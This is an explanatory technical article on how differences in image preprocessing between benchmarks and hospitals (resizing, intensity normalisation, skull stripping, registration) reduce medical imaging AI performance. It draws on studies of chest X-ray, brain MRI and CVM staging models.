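# How Differences in Image Preprocessing Lower the Performance of Medical AI Between Benchmark and Clinic

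## From scanner to score: the path of a medical image

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an X-ray or a scan as input and returns a finding, such as the probability that a lung has collapsed or an outline of a tumour. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights during training on images with known answers. *Doctor’s Orders* (Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved around 700 medical AI applications, about 530 of them for radiology.

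Developers train and test a model on images they have prepared in one fixed way. They may shrink every image to the same size, crop the borders or rescale the pixel values. These changes to a stored image before it enters the model are called preprocessing. A hospital that uses the model may prepare its images differently, sometimes unintentionally, because its software library resizes images with a different routine. This preprocessing mismatch can lower the model's performance even if the patients and their diseases stay the same. It is one source of domain shift, which is any systematic difference between a model's training images and the images it receives in use. Distinguishing it from the other sources requires knowing what happens to an image between the patient and the model's output.

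### Inside the scanner

In a chest X-ray, radiation passes through the patient and reaches a detector, which records how much arrived at each point. The machine corrects this signal for detector flaws, such as defective pixels. The corrected image still seems to lack contrast to a human eye, because a digital detector covers such a wide range of intensities. *Advances in multiscale image processing and its effects on image quality*, a paper on skeletal radiography, treats digital processing of the raw data as necessary, partly for this reason. The machine may then sharpen edges, suppress noise and stretch the contrast. Scanner processing means everything the imaging machine does to its raw signal before it stores the image.

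Medical images use a standard file format called DICOM. DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2022) requires digital X-ray machines to label each image either FOR PROCESSING (corrected for the detector, but in need of more work before display) or FOR PRESENTATION (ready for a reader). It does not specify how manufacturers should produce a FOR PRESENTATION image. The standard describes common parameters as undesirable because detectors and algorithms vary so much, and says manufacturers are expected to record such details in private fields of the file. Two machines can therefore produce valid images of the same chest that differ in sharpness and contrast.

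The scanner maker controls most of this processing, and the hospital controls some of it. According to *Practical guidelines for radiographers to improve computed radiography image quality*, makers supply the processing packages and radiographers choose the right one for each type of examination; a poor choice can reduce the image's contrast. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division for breast X-rays. Many screening centres stay with the maker's options, which give up to six distinct looks on most systems, while some makers tune the processing on site. A later software upgrade can change the look again. The developer of the AI model takes no part in these decisions.

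A brain MRI scan starts further from a picture. The scanner records k-space, a grid of complex numbers that gives the strength and position of each spatial frequency in the image (coarse patterns near the centre of the grid, fine ones towards its edge). Several receiver coils do this at once. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, set out the steps that many commercial scanners then run:

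1. The software surrounds the measured k-space with zeros. This gives the final image more pixels but no new detail. A 256 × 256 measurement padded to twice its width and height becomes a 512 × 512 image.
2. An inverse Fourier transform converts the frequencies into one picture per coil.
3. The software merges the coil pictures pixel by pixel, taking the square root of the sum of their squared magnitudes. If two coils give magnitudes of 3 and 4 at some pixel, the merged value is √(9 + 16) = 5.

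The merged image contains only magnitudes, with no negative or complex values. It may then undergo filtering and lossy compression, which saves space by discarding some detail. *SKM-TEA* (2022), a public collection of knee MRI scans, includes both raw k-space and the scanner's DICOM images, which are not interchangeable with images that a researcher reconstructs from the raw data. The DICOM images have also been through the scanner maker's proprietary post-processing, whose details a model developer usually cannot see.

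### The stored file

The scanner writes the finished image into a DICOM file and sends it to the hospital's image archive. The file contains the pixels and a header with the information needed to interpret them. For a digital X-ray, the 2024 edition of DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* requires the header to record, among other things, whether low pixel values mean dark or light and how many bits each pixel uses. That number runs from 6 to 16, so the largest possible pixel value ranges from 63 to 65,535. A FOR PRESENTATION image also needs display settings, such as a "window", the range of values that a screen should spread between black and white. Another field records whether the image has ever undergone lossy compression, and no program may clear that flag once it is set. A plain-text description of the scanner's processing is optional.

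Some pixel values have a physical meaning and others do not. The header can carry a slope m and an intercept b, and the 2026 edition of DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* gives the conversion from the stored value SV:

output = m × SV + b

In computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections from many X-ray measurements, the output is in Hounsfield units, a scale of X-ray absorption on which water is 0. With a slope of m = 1 and an intercept of b = −1024, a stored value of 1,064 means 40 Hounsfield units. A digital chest X-ray has a fixed slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and a unit listed in the header as "unspecified", so a pixel value of 1,064 has no meaning outside its own image. Pixel values in ordinary MRI have much the same limitation. The scanner maker determines what the header initially contains, but the hospital runs the archive and decides which programs later copy, compress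 or convert the file.

### From file to score

When a radiologist wants a model to analyze an image, the archive has to send the file to the model. In the German study by Schweikhard and colleagues, the archive sent chest X-rays in DICOM format to a separate server inside the radiology department. The server ran a commercial product named InferRead DR Chest. *Navigating the Spectrum* describes an automatic version of this setup, using the same product, that returns results to the radiologists' workstations over the hospital's internal network.

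Preprocessing happens at this point. *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I.-based Medical Imaging Papers* (Kline, Kitamura and colleagues, 2022) defines it broadly as any process that changes the values or number of pixels before the image enters the network. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) converted its chest X-rays from DICOM to PNG, an ordinary picture format, resized them to 518 pixels and reduced the intensities to 256 levels. The detector in the two InferRead studies has 2,900 lines and 2,456 columns, or about 7.1 million pixels, and a 518 × 518 input would keep one value for every 27 or so that it records. An interpolation rule determines that value, and a different rule applied to the same file gives different numbers.

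Brain MRI intensities have no standard unit, and Kline and colleagues note that CT intensities are far more standardised than those of MRI. A common remedy is to subtract the image's mean from every value and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) has the value 600, and the brain as a whole has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100. The model then receives (600 − 400)/100 = 2.0. If the hospital's software computes its statistics over the entire image, including the black air around the head, the mean might be 250 and the standard deviation 200, and the model would receive 1.75 for the same voxel. A methods section might describe both calculations in the same words, as "standardising the intensities".

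The model developer designs the preprocessing, and a commercial product may include all of it. But the hospital or a contractor may crop or convert the image before the product receives it, so the developer shares control of this stage with them, not always knowingly on either side.

The model outputs a score. InferRead DR Chest scores each abnormality from 0 (very unlikely to be present) to 1 (almost certainly present). If the score exceeds the decision threshold, the software highlights the finding and adds it to its written report. A model that outlines tumours on brain MRI typically scores each voxel and outlines those above the threshold. The developer normally supplies a default threshold, which the hospital can change if the product allows it, as InferRead DR Chest does.

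### Benchmarks and test data

A benchmark is a fixed set of images with reference answers that developers use to score and compare their models. *fastMRI* (2018), a benchmark for reconstructing images from incomplete MRI measurements, provides a shared data set, agreed quality measures and a public leaderboard. The leaderboard uses held-out test data, which entrants cannot train on.

The reference answers come from a reference standard, which may be a tissue sample, surgical findings, an old radiology report or expert judgement. For their chest X-rays, Schweikhard and colleagues had two radiologists read every image independently and then settle their disagreements together. The same model can score differently against a different reference standard.

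Developers usually divide their images into training data, from which the model learns, validation data, on which they tune its settings, and an internal test set for the final score. Kline and colleagues ask developers to divide the images by patient, so that no patient's images appear in more than one set. An internal test set comes from the same institutions as the training data and has normally been through the same preprocessing code. External validation, which doesn't involve the validation data, means testing the finished model on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data. Scores tend to be lower there than on the internal test set. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs the model on its live data without showing the output to clinicians, is closer still to real use.

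Benchmark images also tend to be cleaner than a hospital's. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* removed around 6% of its images as outliers, including noisy, blank, and extremely dark or bright images and some that did not show a chest. This filtering is sensible for training, but a hospital's archive still receives such images, and an automatic link will send them to the model.

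### What the metrics measure

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, and calculating it requires no decision threshold. In a made-up example, two patients with the disease score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each diseased patient with each healthy one gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The score of 0.9 is higher than all three healthy scores and 0.4 is higher than two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

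Sensitivity and specificity can only be calculated at a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. In an example with two diseased and three healthy patients, the system flags one of the diseased patients at a threshold of 0.5 (sensitivity 50%) and leaves two of the healthy ones unflagged (specificity 67%). Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises sensitivity to 100%, and specificity stays the same here, although it would usually fall.

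Screening programmes also track the recall rate, the share of people called back for further examination. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 8 have breast cancer, and a system flags 7 of them and 60 of the other 992. Its sensitivity is 87.5% and its specificity is about 94%. If every flag leads to a callback, the recall rate is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%.

Outlines are scored with a different measure, the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. If an expert marks 100 voxels of a brain scan as tumour, the model marks 80, and 72 voxels are in both outlines, the Dice score is 2 × 72/(100 + 80) = 0.8. Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that do not overlap score 0.

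### Splitting the gap in two

With these pieces one can write down what "the gap between benchmark and clinic" consists of. Call the model f, the preprocessing used in training g and the preprocessing at the hospital g′. The expression f∘g means "apply g to the stored image, then give the result to f". M is any metric for which higher is better, such as AUC. The gap is then

M(f∘g, benchmark) − M(f∘g′, clinic)

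Adding and subtracting the same quantity, M(f∘g, clinic), splits it into two parts:

gap = [M(f∘g, benchmark) − M(f∘g, clinic)] + [M(f∘g, clinic) − M(f∘g′, clinic)]

The bracket on the left is the site effect: preprocessing stays fixed while the images change. The bracket on the right is the mismatch effect, in which the images stay fixed and only the preprocessing changes. Say a model reaches an AUC of 0.93 on the benchmark, 0.88 on a hospital's images with the training preprocessing, and 0.84 on the same images with the hospital's own. The gap is 0.09, of which 0.05 is site effect and 0.04 mismatch effect. (The numbers are invented.)

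Researchers can measure the mismatch effect without new patients or retraining. They run the same weights on the same stored images twice, once with g and once with g′, and compare both sets of results with the same reference answers. This requires the original files. If the hospital has kept only a compressed 8-bit copy, researchers cannot apply g to the image as the scanner stored it, and part of the loss from the mismatch is counted in the site effect. The result is also specific to the hospital where it is measured. Swapping g for g′ on the benchmark images could give a larger or smaller effect, since a resizing routine that blurs small nodules does little harm in a collection that has hardly any.

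The site effect combines differences in patients, in how common and how advanced the disease is, in the reference standard, and in scanner processing, which happens before the file exists. Researchers could in principle separate out the effect of scanner processing too, because the DICOM standard allows hospitals to archive FOR PROCESSING images and process them again with other algorithms. A researcher could then make two versions of one exposure and run the model on both. But Mackenzie and colleagues report that, in mammography at least, hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed images for long.

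Many studies report only the sum of the site effect and the mismatch effect. They give one score from the benchmark and a lower one from a hospital, so a drop of 0.09 could be all site effect, all mismatch effect or anything in between. One effect can also be negative and hide part of the other. A paper's methods section can describe the preprocessing differences that create a mismatch. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), a multicentre study of chest X-rays, clipped extreme pixel values in its main data set before normalising the images, but normalised images from other data sets without clipping. A difference in score between those sets may come partly from the patients and partly from the missing step.

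The clipping step may well matter little, but its range is unclear. The paper gives it as the mean plus or minus three times the variance. In a 16-bit image with a standard deviation of 1,000, the variance is a million, far above the largest value a pixel can hold, so clipping to that range would change nothing. The researchers probably meant the standard deviation. An engineer who followed the text literally would build a different g from one who corrected it.

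## How much image preparation leading models depend on

A chest X-ray may need only resizing and rescaling before it enters a model. A brain MRI scan often goes through six or more operations, the slowest of which takes minutes per scan. Developers can train a model without several of these operations and lose little performance, but skipping an operation that was used in training can do more damage, because the model's weights have adapted to images processed that way.

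### The steps of a brain MRI pipeline

An MRI examination for a brain tumour typically produces four series of images: T1, T1 after an injection of contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR. Each makes different tissues look bright. The patient may move between series, so software first shifts and rotates them until they line up. In *Negligible effect of brain MRI data preprocessing for tumor segmentation*, Kondrateva, Druzhinina and colleagues (2022) treat this alignment as mandatory for a model that uses several series, because a single tumour outline has to fit all of them. Later steps make the scans of different patients more alike.

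One of these is reorientation. A scan file stores a three-dimensional grid of values, and files differ in the order and direction of the grid's axes. The software reorders and flips the axes to match one convention. This loses no information and works the same whether or not the patient has a disease, but it relies on a correct file header. If the header is wrong, a tumour in the left half of the brain can appear in the right half.

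Resampling gives all scans the same voxel size, often 1 × 1 × 1 mm. A network processes the voxel grid without being given the voxel size in millimetres. Without resampling, a tumour would span five times as many slices at 1 mm thickness as at 5 mm. But to convert 5 mm slices to 1 mm, the software calculates about four out of every five slices from their neighbours. A small lesion that the thick slices blurred stays blurred, and converting to larger voxels can blur a lesion that was sharp.

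Intensity normalisation subtracts the mean from each voxel value and divides by the standard deviation, usually after clipping the extremes. *MIST* (Celaya, Lim and colleagues, 2024), a framework for training models that outline organs and tumours, clips each MRI scan at its 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles. An adult brain fills roughly 1.4 litres, or 1.4 million voxels of 1 mm. If the percentiles are calculated from the brain alone, the brightest 0.5% is about 7,000 voxels, or 7 millilitres. A small tumour that takes up a lot of contrast agent could fall mostly within that range and lose its internal detail. A large tumour shifts the mean and standard deviation, which changes the normalised values of the healthy tissue around it.

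The N4 algorithm estimates and removes the bias field, a gradual drift in brightness across the image caused by unevenness in the scanner's magnetic field. Swelling around a tumour can also appear as a broad, gradual change in brightness, so N4 may remove some of that too.

Skull stripping, or brain extraction, sets everything outside the brain to zero, including the skull, the scalp and the eyes. Pacheco, de Souza e Cassia and Silva (2022) write in *Towards fully automated deep-learning-based brain tumor segmentation* that even experts find the border hard to draw in places, such as near the cerebellum. Automatic tools have particular trouble with diseased brains. If a tool classifies a tumour at the brain's surface as outside the brain, it deletes the tumour, and no later step can restore it.

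Registration aligns the brain with a template. Affine registration shifts, rotates, scales and shears the whole head, which removes differences in position and overall size. Deformable registration also warps the brain locally so individual structures match the template. The template normally has no tumour, so the warping may squeeze a mass or push displaced tissue back to its usual place. It can also reduce differences in shape that are signs of disease, such as shrinkage of certain regions in dementia.

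Developers vary the order of the steps and skip some. A typical script in *DeepNeuro*, a brain imaging toolbox (Beers, Brown and colleagues, 2018), corrects the bias field before it aligns the series and strips the skull. Kondrateva and colleagues compared 11 publications on brain MRI. Ten mention skull stripping, seven mention registration to an atlas (a standard template brain), four mention bias-field correction and two mention noise removal.

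### How nnU-Net chooses its settings

nnU-Net, one of the most widely used systems for outlining structures in medical images, makes many of these decisions automatically. It trains a U-Net, a type of network from 2015 that condenses an image in stages and then expands it again into an outline. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, describe how it configures itself. The program crops every training image to the region with non-zero values. It then compiles a "fingerprint" of the training set, which includes:

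- the image sizes, the voxel sizes and the type of scan
- the number of cases and of structures to outline
- the mean, the standard deviation and the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the intensities inside those structures

nnU-Net uses fixed rules to convert the dataset fingerprint into settings. The target voxel size is normally the median of the training set, calculated separately for each axis. The scans in *MRI Breast tissue segmentation using nnU-Net for biomechanical modeling* (2024) had a median voxel size of 1.29 × 0.66 × 0.66 mm, which nnU-Net used as its target. For a hospital scan with 3 mm slices, interpolation would more than double the number of slices before this model processed it.

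nnU-Net applies a different rule if the voxels are more than three times as long in one direction as in another and the image has correspondingly few slices. For the long axis, it then uses the 10th percentile of the spacings in the dataset, a value near the thinnest slices. ACDC, a collection of heart MRI scans, has a median slice spacing of 10 mm and a voxel size of 1.56 mm within the slice. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) lists a target slice spacing of 5 mm for it.

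nnU-Net standardises each MRI scan with the scan's own mean and standard deviation. For CT, whose units have a physical meaning, it uses constants from the training set. There is an extra rule for MRI: if cropping made the training images at least 25% smaller on average, the program calculates the mean and the standard deviation from non-zero voxels only. Skull-stripped brains easily meet this condition. A common atlas grid of 240 × 240 × 155 voxels contains 8.9 million voxels. The brain tumour set in the 2019 study has a median size of 138 × 169 × 138, or 3.2 million, which is 64% less.

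nnU-Net applies the same settings to new images as in training, so a hospital that runs the full program gets the training preprocessing along with the model. This prevents many mismatches, but not those already in the image file. If a developer trained on skull-stripped scans and a hospital sends a scan straight from its archive, the non-zero voxels will include the scalp, the skull and probably noise from the air around the head. Normalization will then give every brain voxel a different value than it would have had in training.

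MIST uses similar rules with different cutoffs. It ignores zero voxels if a data set has, on average, fewer than 0.2 non-zero voxels for each zero voxel. Two well-designed frameworks could therefore standardise the same scan differently.

### Configuration against architecture

Isensee and colleagues built nnU-Net to test the idea that these settings matter more than the design of the network. Some of their evidence came from the 2019 KiTS challenge, in which more than 100 competitors outlined kidneys and kidney tumours on CT. The top 15 entries were all variants of the 3D U-Net. The winner added residual connections, which are shortcuts around some of the layers, but other teams that used them finished throughout the ranking. nnU-Net later took first place on the open leaderboard without residual connections.

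The settings in this comparison include many besides preprocessing, such as the training schedule and the size of the image blocks that the network processes at once. Isensee and colleagues found no clear relation between any single setting and the score. The spread in scores among similar networks shows that configuration matters a great deal, but how much of that spread comes from preprocessing is unknown.

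*nnU-Net Revisited* repeated the argument with 19 configurations on six data sets. The transformer-based network SwinUNETR reached a Dice score of 0.81 on the 2023 KiTS data inside nnU-Net, but only 0.53 inside a competing framework, Auto3DSeg. The original nnU-Net scored 0.86, and the best network in the comparison reached 0.89. SwinUNETR's score therefore differed far more between frameworks than scores differed between good networks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of preprocessing, because the frameworks also train differently. Auto3DSeg loads pretrained weights for SwinUNETR by default, and the researchers kept that setting, but they trained the network from scratch inside nnU-Net. Auto3DSeg gave the better result on one of the six data sets.

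A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating a preprocessing step. On ACDC, a newer network, MedNeXt, had a Dice score of 0.927 with 1 mm voxels, while a large version of nnU-Net had 0.917 with its default voxels of 5 × 1.56 × 1.56 mm. With 1 mm voxels, nnU-Net scored 0.926, nearly matching MedNeXt. On abdominal CT scans, the same change closed about half of the gap. The researchers had to change the block size along with the voxel size, so the effect is not due to resampling alone. The effect is also only about 0.01, and each model was tested at the voxel size used to train it.

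### What BraTS entrants receive

The brain tumour segmentation challenge (BraTS) is the main benchmark for outlining brain tumours on MRI. Every year its organisers collect scans from several institutions, publish some with expert outlines and rank the entrants on a hidden test set. They also do most of the preprocessing. They align the scans with an atlas, resample them to 1 mm voxels and strip the skull, and experts correct the brain masks by hand.

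A hospital that wants to use a BraTS model has to reproduce this preparation for each patient. The software steps are feasible, but Pacheco and colleagues describe the manual correction as tedious and not always possible in practice. A fully automatic system would pass any mistakes made by the skull-stripping tool on to the model.

Beers and colleagues warned in 2018 that slight differences in preprocessing can cause "catastrophic prediction failures", but they did not measure any. Pacheco and colleagues measured the effect of skull stripping. The public tumour outlines only fit the preprocessed scans, so they built a pipeline to align the original scans with the outlines. They then compared common skull-stripping tools by how well a tumour model performed on the scans each tool produced. A poor choice of tool could reduce tumour segmentation performance by up to 15.7%, which would lower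 a Dice score of 0.85 to about 0.72.

A more accurate brain mask can lead to worse results from the tumour model. In one patient, the tool DeepMedic produced a brain mask with a Dice score of 0.96, and BrainMaGe produced one with 0.92. The tumour model then scored 0.57 after DeepMedic and 0.80 after BrainMaGe. DeepMedic made few errors, but they were near the tumour, while BrainMaGe mainly left in tissue that was not brain.

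Pacheco and colleagues also trained tumour models on scans with the skull still in place. These models were competitive with the best combinations of skull stripping and tumour model, and took a fraction of the time. The tumour model could therefore learn the task without skull stripping. Its performance depended on skull stripping being similar in training and in use, which a developer can achieve by removing the step from both.

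Kondrateva and colleagues also found little benefit from most preprocessing steps. They started from the original DICOM scans of 320 patients in three data sets and trained two kinds of network, nnU-Net and a transformer, with eight pipelines. Giving all scans the same voxel size was the only essential step. Bias-field correction, noise removal and histogram matching (which forces all scans to have the same distribution of intensities) did not improve the results. Skull stripping gave a small but statistically significant gain, mainly in data sets of fewer than 100 patients. The researchers suggest that intensity corrections don't help because they also reduce variation in the signal.

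Kondrateva and colleagues preprocessed each model's training and test images in the same way, so their title's claim that preprocessing has a "negligible effect" doesn't contradict a loss of 15.7%. Their result applies to a developer who can retrain the model, which a hospital usually can't do.

### Eight levels of preparation

The most detailed comparison so far is *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?*, a June 2026 preprint by Pang, Tang and colleagues. They studied foundation models, which learn general features from a large collection of scans before being adapted to a particular task. They prepared 20,000 brain MRI volumes from 26 data sets at eight levels of preprocessing.

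| Level | Preprocessing | Seconds per volume | Cost relative to P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Crop or pad to a fixed size | 1.92 | 0.39 |
| P1 | P0 plus basic spatial standardisation | 3.40 | 0.70 |
| P2 | P1 plus clipping and intensity normalisation | 4.87 | 1.00 |
| P3 | P2 plus N4 | 60.07 | 12.33 |
| P4 | P2 plus skull stripping | 31.94 | 6.56 |
| P5 | P2 plus affine registration | 6.69 | 1.37 |
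| P6 | P2 plus affine and deformable registration | 178.54 | 36.66 |
| P7 | P2 plus N4, skull stripping and affine registration | 89.12 | 18.30 |

Processing all 20,000 volumes one after another would take about 27 hours at P2 and 41 days at P6. Much of this processing time recurs in the clinic, because the hospital has to prepare each new scan the same way.

The network was a vision transformer, which divides a scan into small cubes and learns how they relate to each other. Pang and colleagues pretrained it without any diagnoses, using two objectives that both hide half of the cubes. Masked autoencoding (MAE) trains the network to reconstruct the hidden voxels, while joint-embedding predictive learning (JEPA) trains it to predict a numerical description of the hidden part. After pretraining, the network serves as an encoder that converts a scan into a list of numbers, which a small additional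 model uses to make a prediction.

With both objectives, training at P0 and P1 collapsed before the network had gone through the data once. The calculations produced invalid numbers, and the network stopped learning. P2, which differs from P1 only in clipping and normalising the intensities, was stable for all 100 passes. Kondrateva and colleagues normalised the intensities in all eight of their pipelines, so they could not have seen what happens without this step. Pang and colleagues caution that a different optimiser or a different way of scaling the loss might make P0 and P1 trainable.

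They then tested the encoders on four families of tasks:

- predicting whether a glioma, a common type of brain tumour, has a mutation in an IDH gene (495 patients)
- detecting mild cognitive impairment, which can precede dementia (235 scans)
- estimating the age of people between 2 and 39 (3,578 scans)
- outlining tumours in adults and children from BraTS (1,350 cases)

To combine the results, the researchers expressed each score relative to the best preprocessing level for that task and gave the four families equal weight. Going from P2 to the best level improved the total by 3.4 percentage points with MAE and 1.8 with JEPA. Even these gains may slightly overstate the benefit of heavier preprocessing, because the researchers identified the best level from the same results.

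The gains varied by task. With a linear classifier on top of the encoder, P7 raised the best AUC for cognitive impairment by 9.9%, and P6 raised the best AUC for IDH by 1.3%. Tumour outlining gained nothing, but all encoders in that test received the same BraTS images, which were already aligned and skull-stripped. P2 may be enough for pretraining such an encoder, but the experiment did not test whether it is enough for a hospital's own tumour scans.

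Pang and colleagues also compared P2 with the best level in 24 individual settings, and only one difference remained significant after correction for multiple testing. This is weaker evidence against heavy preprocessing than it seems. In six of the settings P2 was the best level, so it was compared with itself. Another 13 settings had only five scores per level, one from each fifth of the data. The test compares the real result with the results of flipping the signs of the five differences. Five signs can be combined in only 2⁵ = 32 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is above the usual limit of 0.05 even if a heavier level scores higher in all five parts.

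This happened four times, all with MAE, and each time the AUC rose by about 0.08, a sizeable gain that the test could not confirm. Only five comparisons could have reached significance, and one did. In that comparison, adding N4 reduced the average error of a linear age predictor on the JEPA encoder from 2.98 to 2.76 years. Another predictor, which averages the ages of the most similar scans, already had an error of 2.47 years at P2.

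### When training and use differ

Most of the study keeps preprocessing the same in training and use, but one experiment also tests mismatches. Pang and colleagues tested how well encoders pretrained at P2 and at P7 classified cognitive impairment on both versions of the scans. Because 37 of the 235 scans were also in the pretraining collection, they pretrained the encoders again without the overlapping scans and repeated the test. The table gives the AUC of a linear classifier.

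| Objective | Encoder pretrained at | P2 scans | P7 scans | P2 scans, no overlap | P7 scans, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | P2 | 0.676 | 0.729 | 0.664 | 0.721 |
| JEPA | P7 | 0.638 | 0.753 | 0.605 | 0.697 |
| MAE | P2 | 0.679 | 0.733 | 0.626 | 0.761 |
| MAE | P7 | 0.657 | 0.746 | 0.659 | 0.753 |

The encoders pretrained at P7 did much worse on P2 scans. The AUC fell by 0.116 with JEPA and 0.088 with MAE. Without the overlapping scans, it fell by 0.092 with JEPA and 0.093 with MAE. The patients and diagnoses were identical, so population differences cannot explain the drop.

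Performance might drop more than this in a hospital. Pang and colleagues appear to have trained the linear classifier separately on each version of the scans, so unfamiliar preprocessing affected only the encoder. In a finished product, the classifier would also be fixed, so unfamiliar preprocessing could affect both.

The mismatch between encoder and scans explains only part of the loss. P2 scans also seem harder to classify in general, since even the JEPA encoder pretrained on them reached only 0.676, which is 0.078 below the best result of 0.753. That leaves 0.038 of the total loss for the mismatch between the P7 encoder and the P2 scans. In the repeat without overlap, this remainder was 0.059 with JEPA but negative with MAE, where the P7 encoder did better on P2 scans than the P2 encoder did. The overall drop is consistent, but the shares due to harder images and to a mismatched encoder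 vary.

The opposite mismatch improved performance. Encoders pretrained at P2 had a higher AUC on P7 scans than on P2 scans in all four comparisons, by 0.053 to 0.135. In the original test, switching only the scans to P7 recovered 68.6% (JEPA) and 81.1% (MAE) of the advantage of using P7 throughout. This may be because P2 leaves more variation in the training images, so the encoder learns to handle a wider range of inputs. However, average precision, which depends more heavily on the highest-scoring cases, fell slightly with JEPA, from 0.632 to 0.623. With 235 scans, an AUC around 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.035, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

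### Which steps are indispensable

A model that combines several MRI series needs them to be aligned, on a common voxel grid, and with some form of intensity normalisation. N4 bias field correction, noise removal and histogram matching seem to be more habit than necessity, at least for outlining tumours with a modern network. Skull stripping has a small benefit that matters most when there are few training scans.

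Scarce training data may be the best reason for heavier preprocessing. When Pang and colleagues trained their network for IDH prediction from scratch, without pretraining on the 20,000 volumes, the AUC rose from 0.685 at P2 to 0.794 at P6. With JEPA pretraining, the same change raised it only from 0.865 to 0.877. Putting all brains in the same position and shape may help a network that has learned from few scans but be unnecessary after training on many. For cognitive impairment, however, training from scratch worked best at P2.

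These conclusions about what a developer can omit rest partly on one preprint, which tested a single size of one architecture on research data sets. They also stop applying once training is over. If a developer trained a model on skull-stripped images, even just out of habit, the hospital has to strip skulls in much the same way unless someone has tested that model without it.

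## Why benchmark scores do not reveal the dependence

A developer cannot tell from a benchmark score how strongly a model depends on its preprocessing. Two models may both reach an AUC of 0.93, even if a different resizing routine would lower one to 0.80 and leave the other unchanged. They rank equally because nobody has tested either with another routine.

### One program prepares every image

Training and test images normally go through the same preprocessing program, called g in the first section, so benchmark scores are computed with g. The model does not receive images processed by the hospital's program, g′, until the hospital installs it.

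Even a programming error can escape notice this way. If a program accidentally mirrors every chest X-ray, the heart appears on the wrong side in both the training and test images, so the score is about as good as it would have been without the error. The model will then receive unfamiliar images at any hospital whose software orients them correctly. BraTS entrants are even less likely to see a mismatch, since the organisers do most of the preprocessing for them.

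Testing on another hospital's images only partly helps, because developers normally run those images through the same preprocessing program they used before. The test exposes the model to new patients and scanners but not to different preprocessing.

*Does predictive accuracy reflect anatomical attention in CVM staging?* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared internal and external scores for six ways of preparing the same images. Cervical vertebral maturation (CVM) staging uses a side-view X-ray of the head to estimate how much growth a patient has left. Three of the neck vertebrae change shape during puberty, and orthodontists sort these changes into six stages to decide when to start treatment.

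The researchers collected 708 images from three makers' machines and used 566 for training and 142 for internal validation. They held out another 200 images from a fourth maker, Vatech. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (Swin) on each version of the images. Four versions included min–max scaling, which stretches the pixel values to a fixed range such as 0 to 1. One of these added CLAHE, which raises the contrast separately in each small region of the image. The table gives the share of images that each model assigned to exactly the right stage, averaged over three training runs.

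| Preparation | ResNet-50, internal | ResNet-50, Vatech | Swin, internal | Swin, Vatech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, unprocessed | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Cropped to the neck | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Cropped, min–max | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Cropped, min–max, CLAHE | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Cropped, min–max, mean and standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
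| Cropped, min–max, histogram processing | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

ResNet-50's accuracy varied twice as much on the Vatech images as on the internal images, while Swin's varied by about the same amount on both. Jiang and colleagues describe the internal accuracy of both networks as varying within a narrow range, but this is true only of ResNet-50.

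The change in the pipelines' ranking between internal and Vatech images is a bigger problem for a developer than the spread in their scores. With Swin, standardising with the mean and standard deviation tied for second place internally and came last on the Vatech images. With ResNet-50, it was second to last internally and came first on Vatech. Cropping alone left ResNet-50's internal accuracy unchanged but lowered its accuracy on Vatech images from 0.43 to 0.37. A developer who picked a pipeline by its internal score would have had little idea how well it would perform on the fourth machine.

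Many of these differences may be due to chance, because an accuracy of about 0.5 on 142 images has a standard error of 0.04. The researchers compared each network's best pipeline with the other five on the Vatech images, and only one of the ten differences was significant (p = 0.032, between ResNet-50's best and worst pipelines). But some of their p-values are hard to reconcile with the table. Swin's best and worst pipelines have accuracies of 0.42 and 0.29, a difference of 26 correct answers on the same 200 images, yet the reported p-value is 0.478. Even if the two versions never got the same image right, an ordinary paired test would give a p-value of about 0.03. The researchers may have tested a single training run instead of the average.

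Swin's results on the Vatech images are also poor in absolute terms. Stage 4 accounts for 70 of the 200 images, so a program that always answered "stage 4" would score 0.35. Swin scored clearly above 0.35 with only one of the six pipelines.

The Vatech images each model received went through the same pipeline as its training images, so this comparison has no preprocessing mismatch. The drop in accuracy on the unfamiliar machine still depended on the pipeline, and ranged from 0.05 to 0.16 with ResNet-50 and from 0.13 to 0.27 with Swin.

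### Images that never reach the test set

Developers also remove images that might have exposed a weakness. The chest X-ray project that discarded 6% of its images as outliers is a typical case. Jiang and colleagues excluded blurred images, images with obscured vertebrae, and images whose stage two orthodontists could not agree on. The images in the last group are probably the hardest for a model too.

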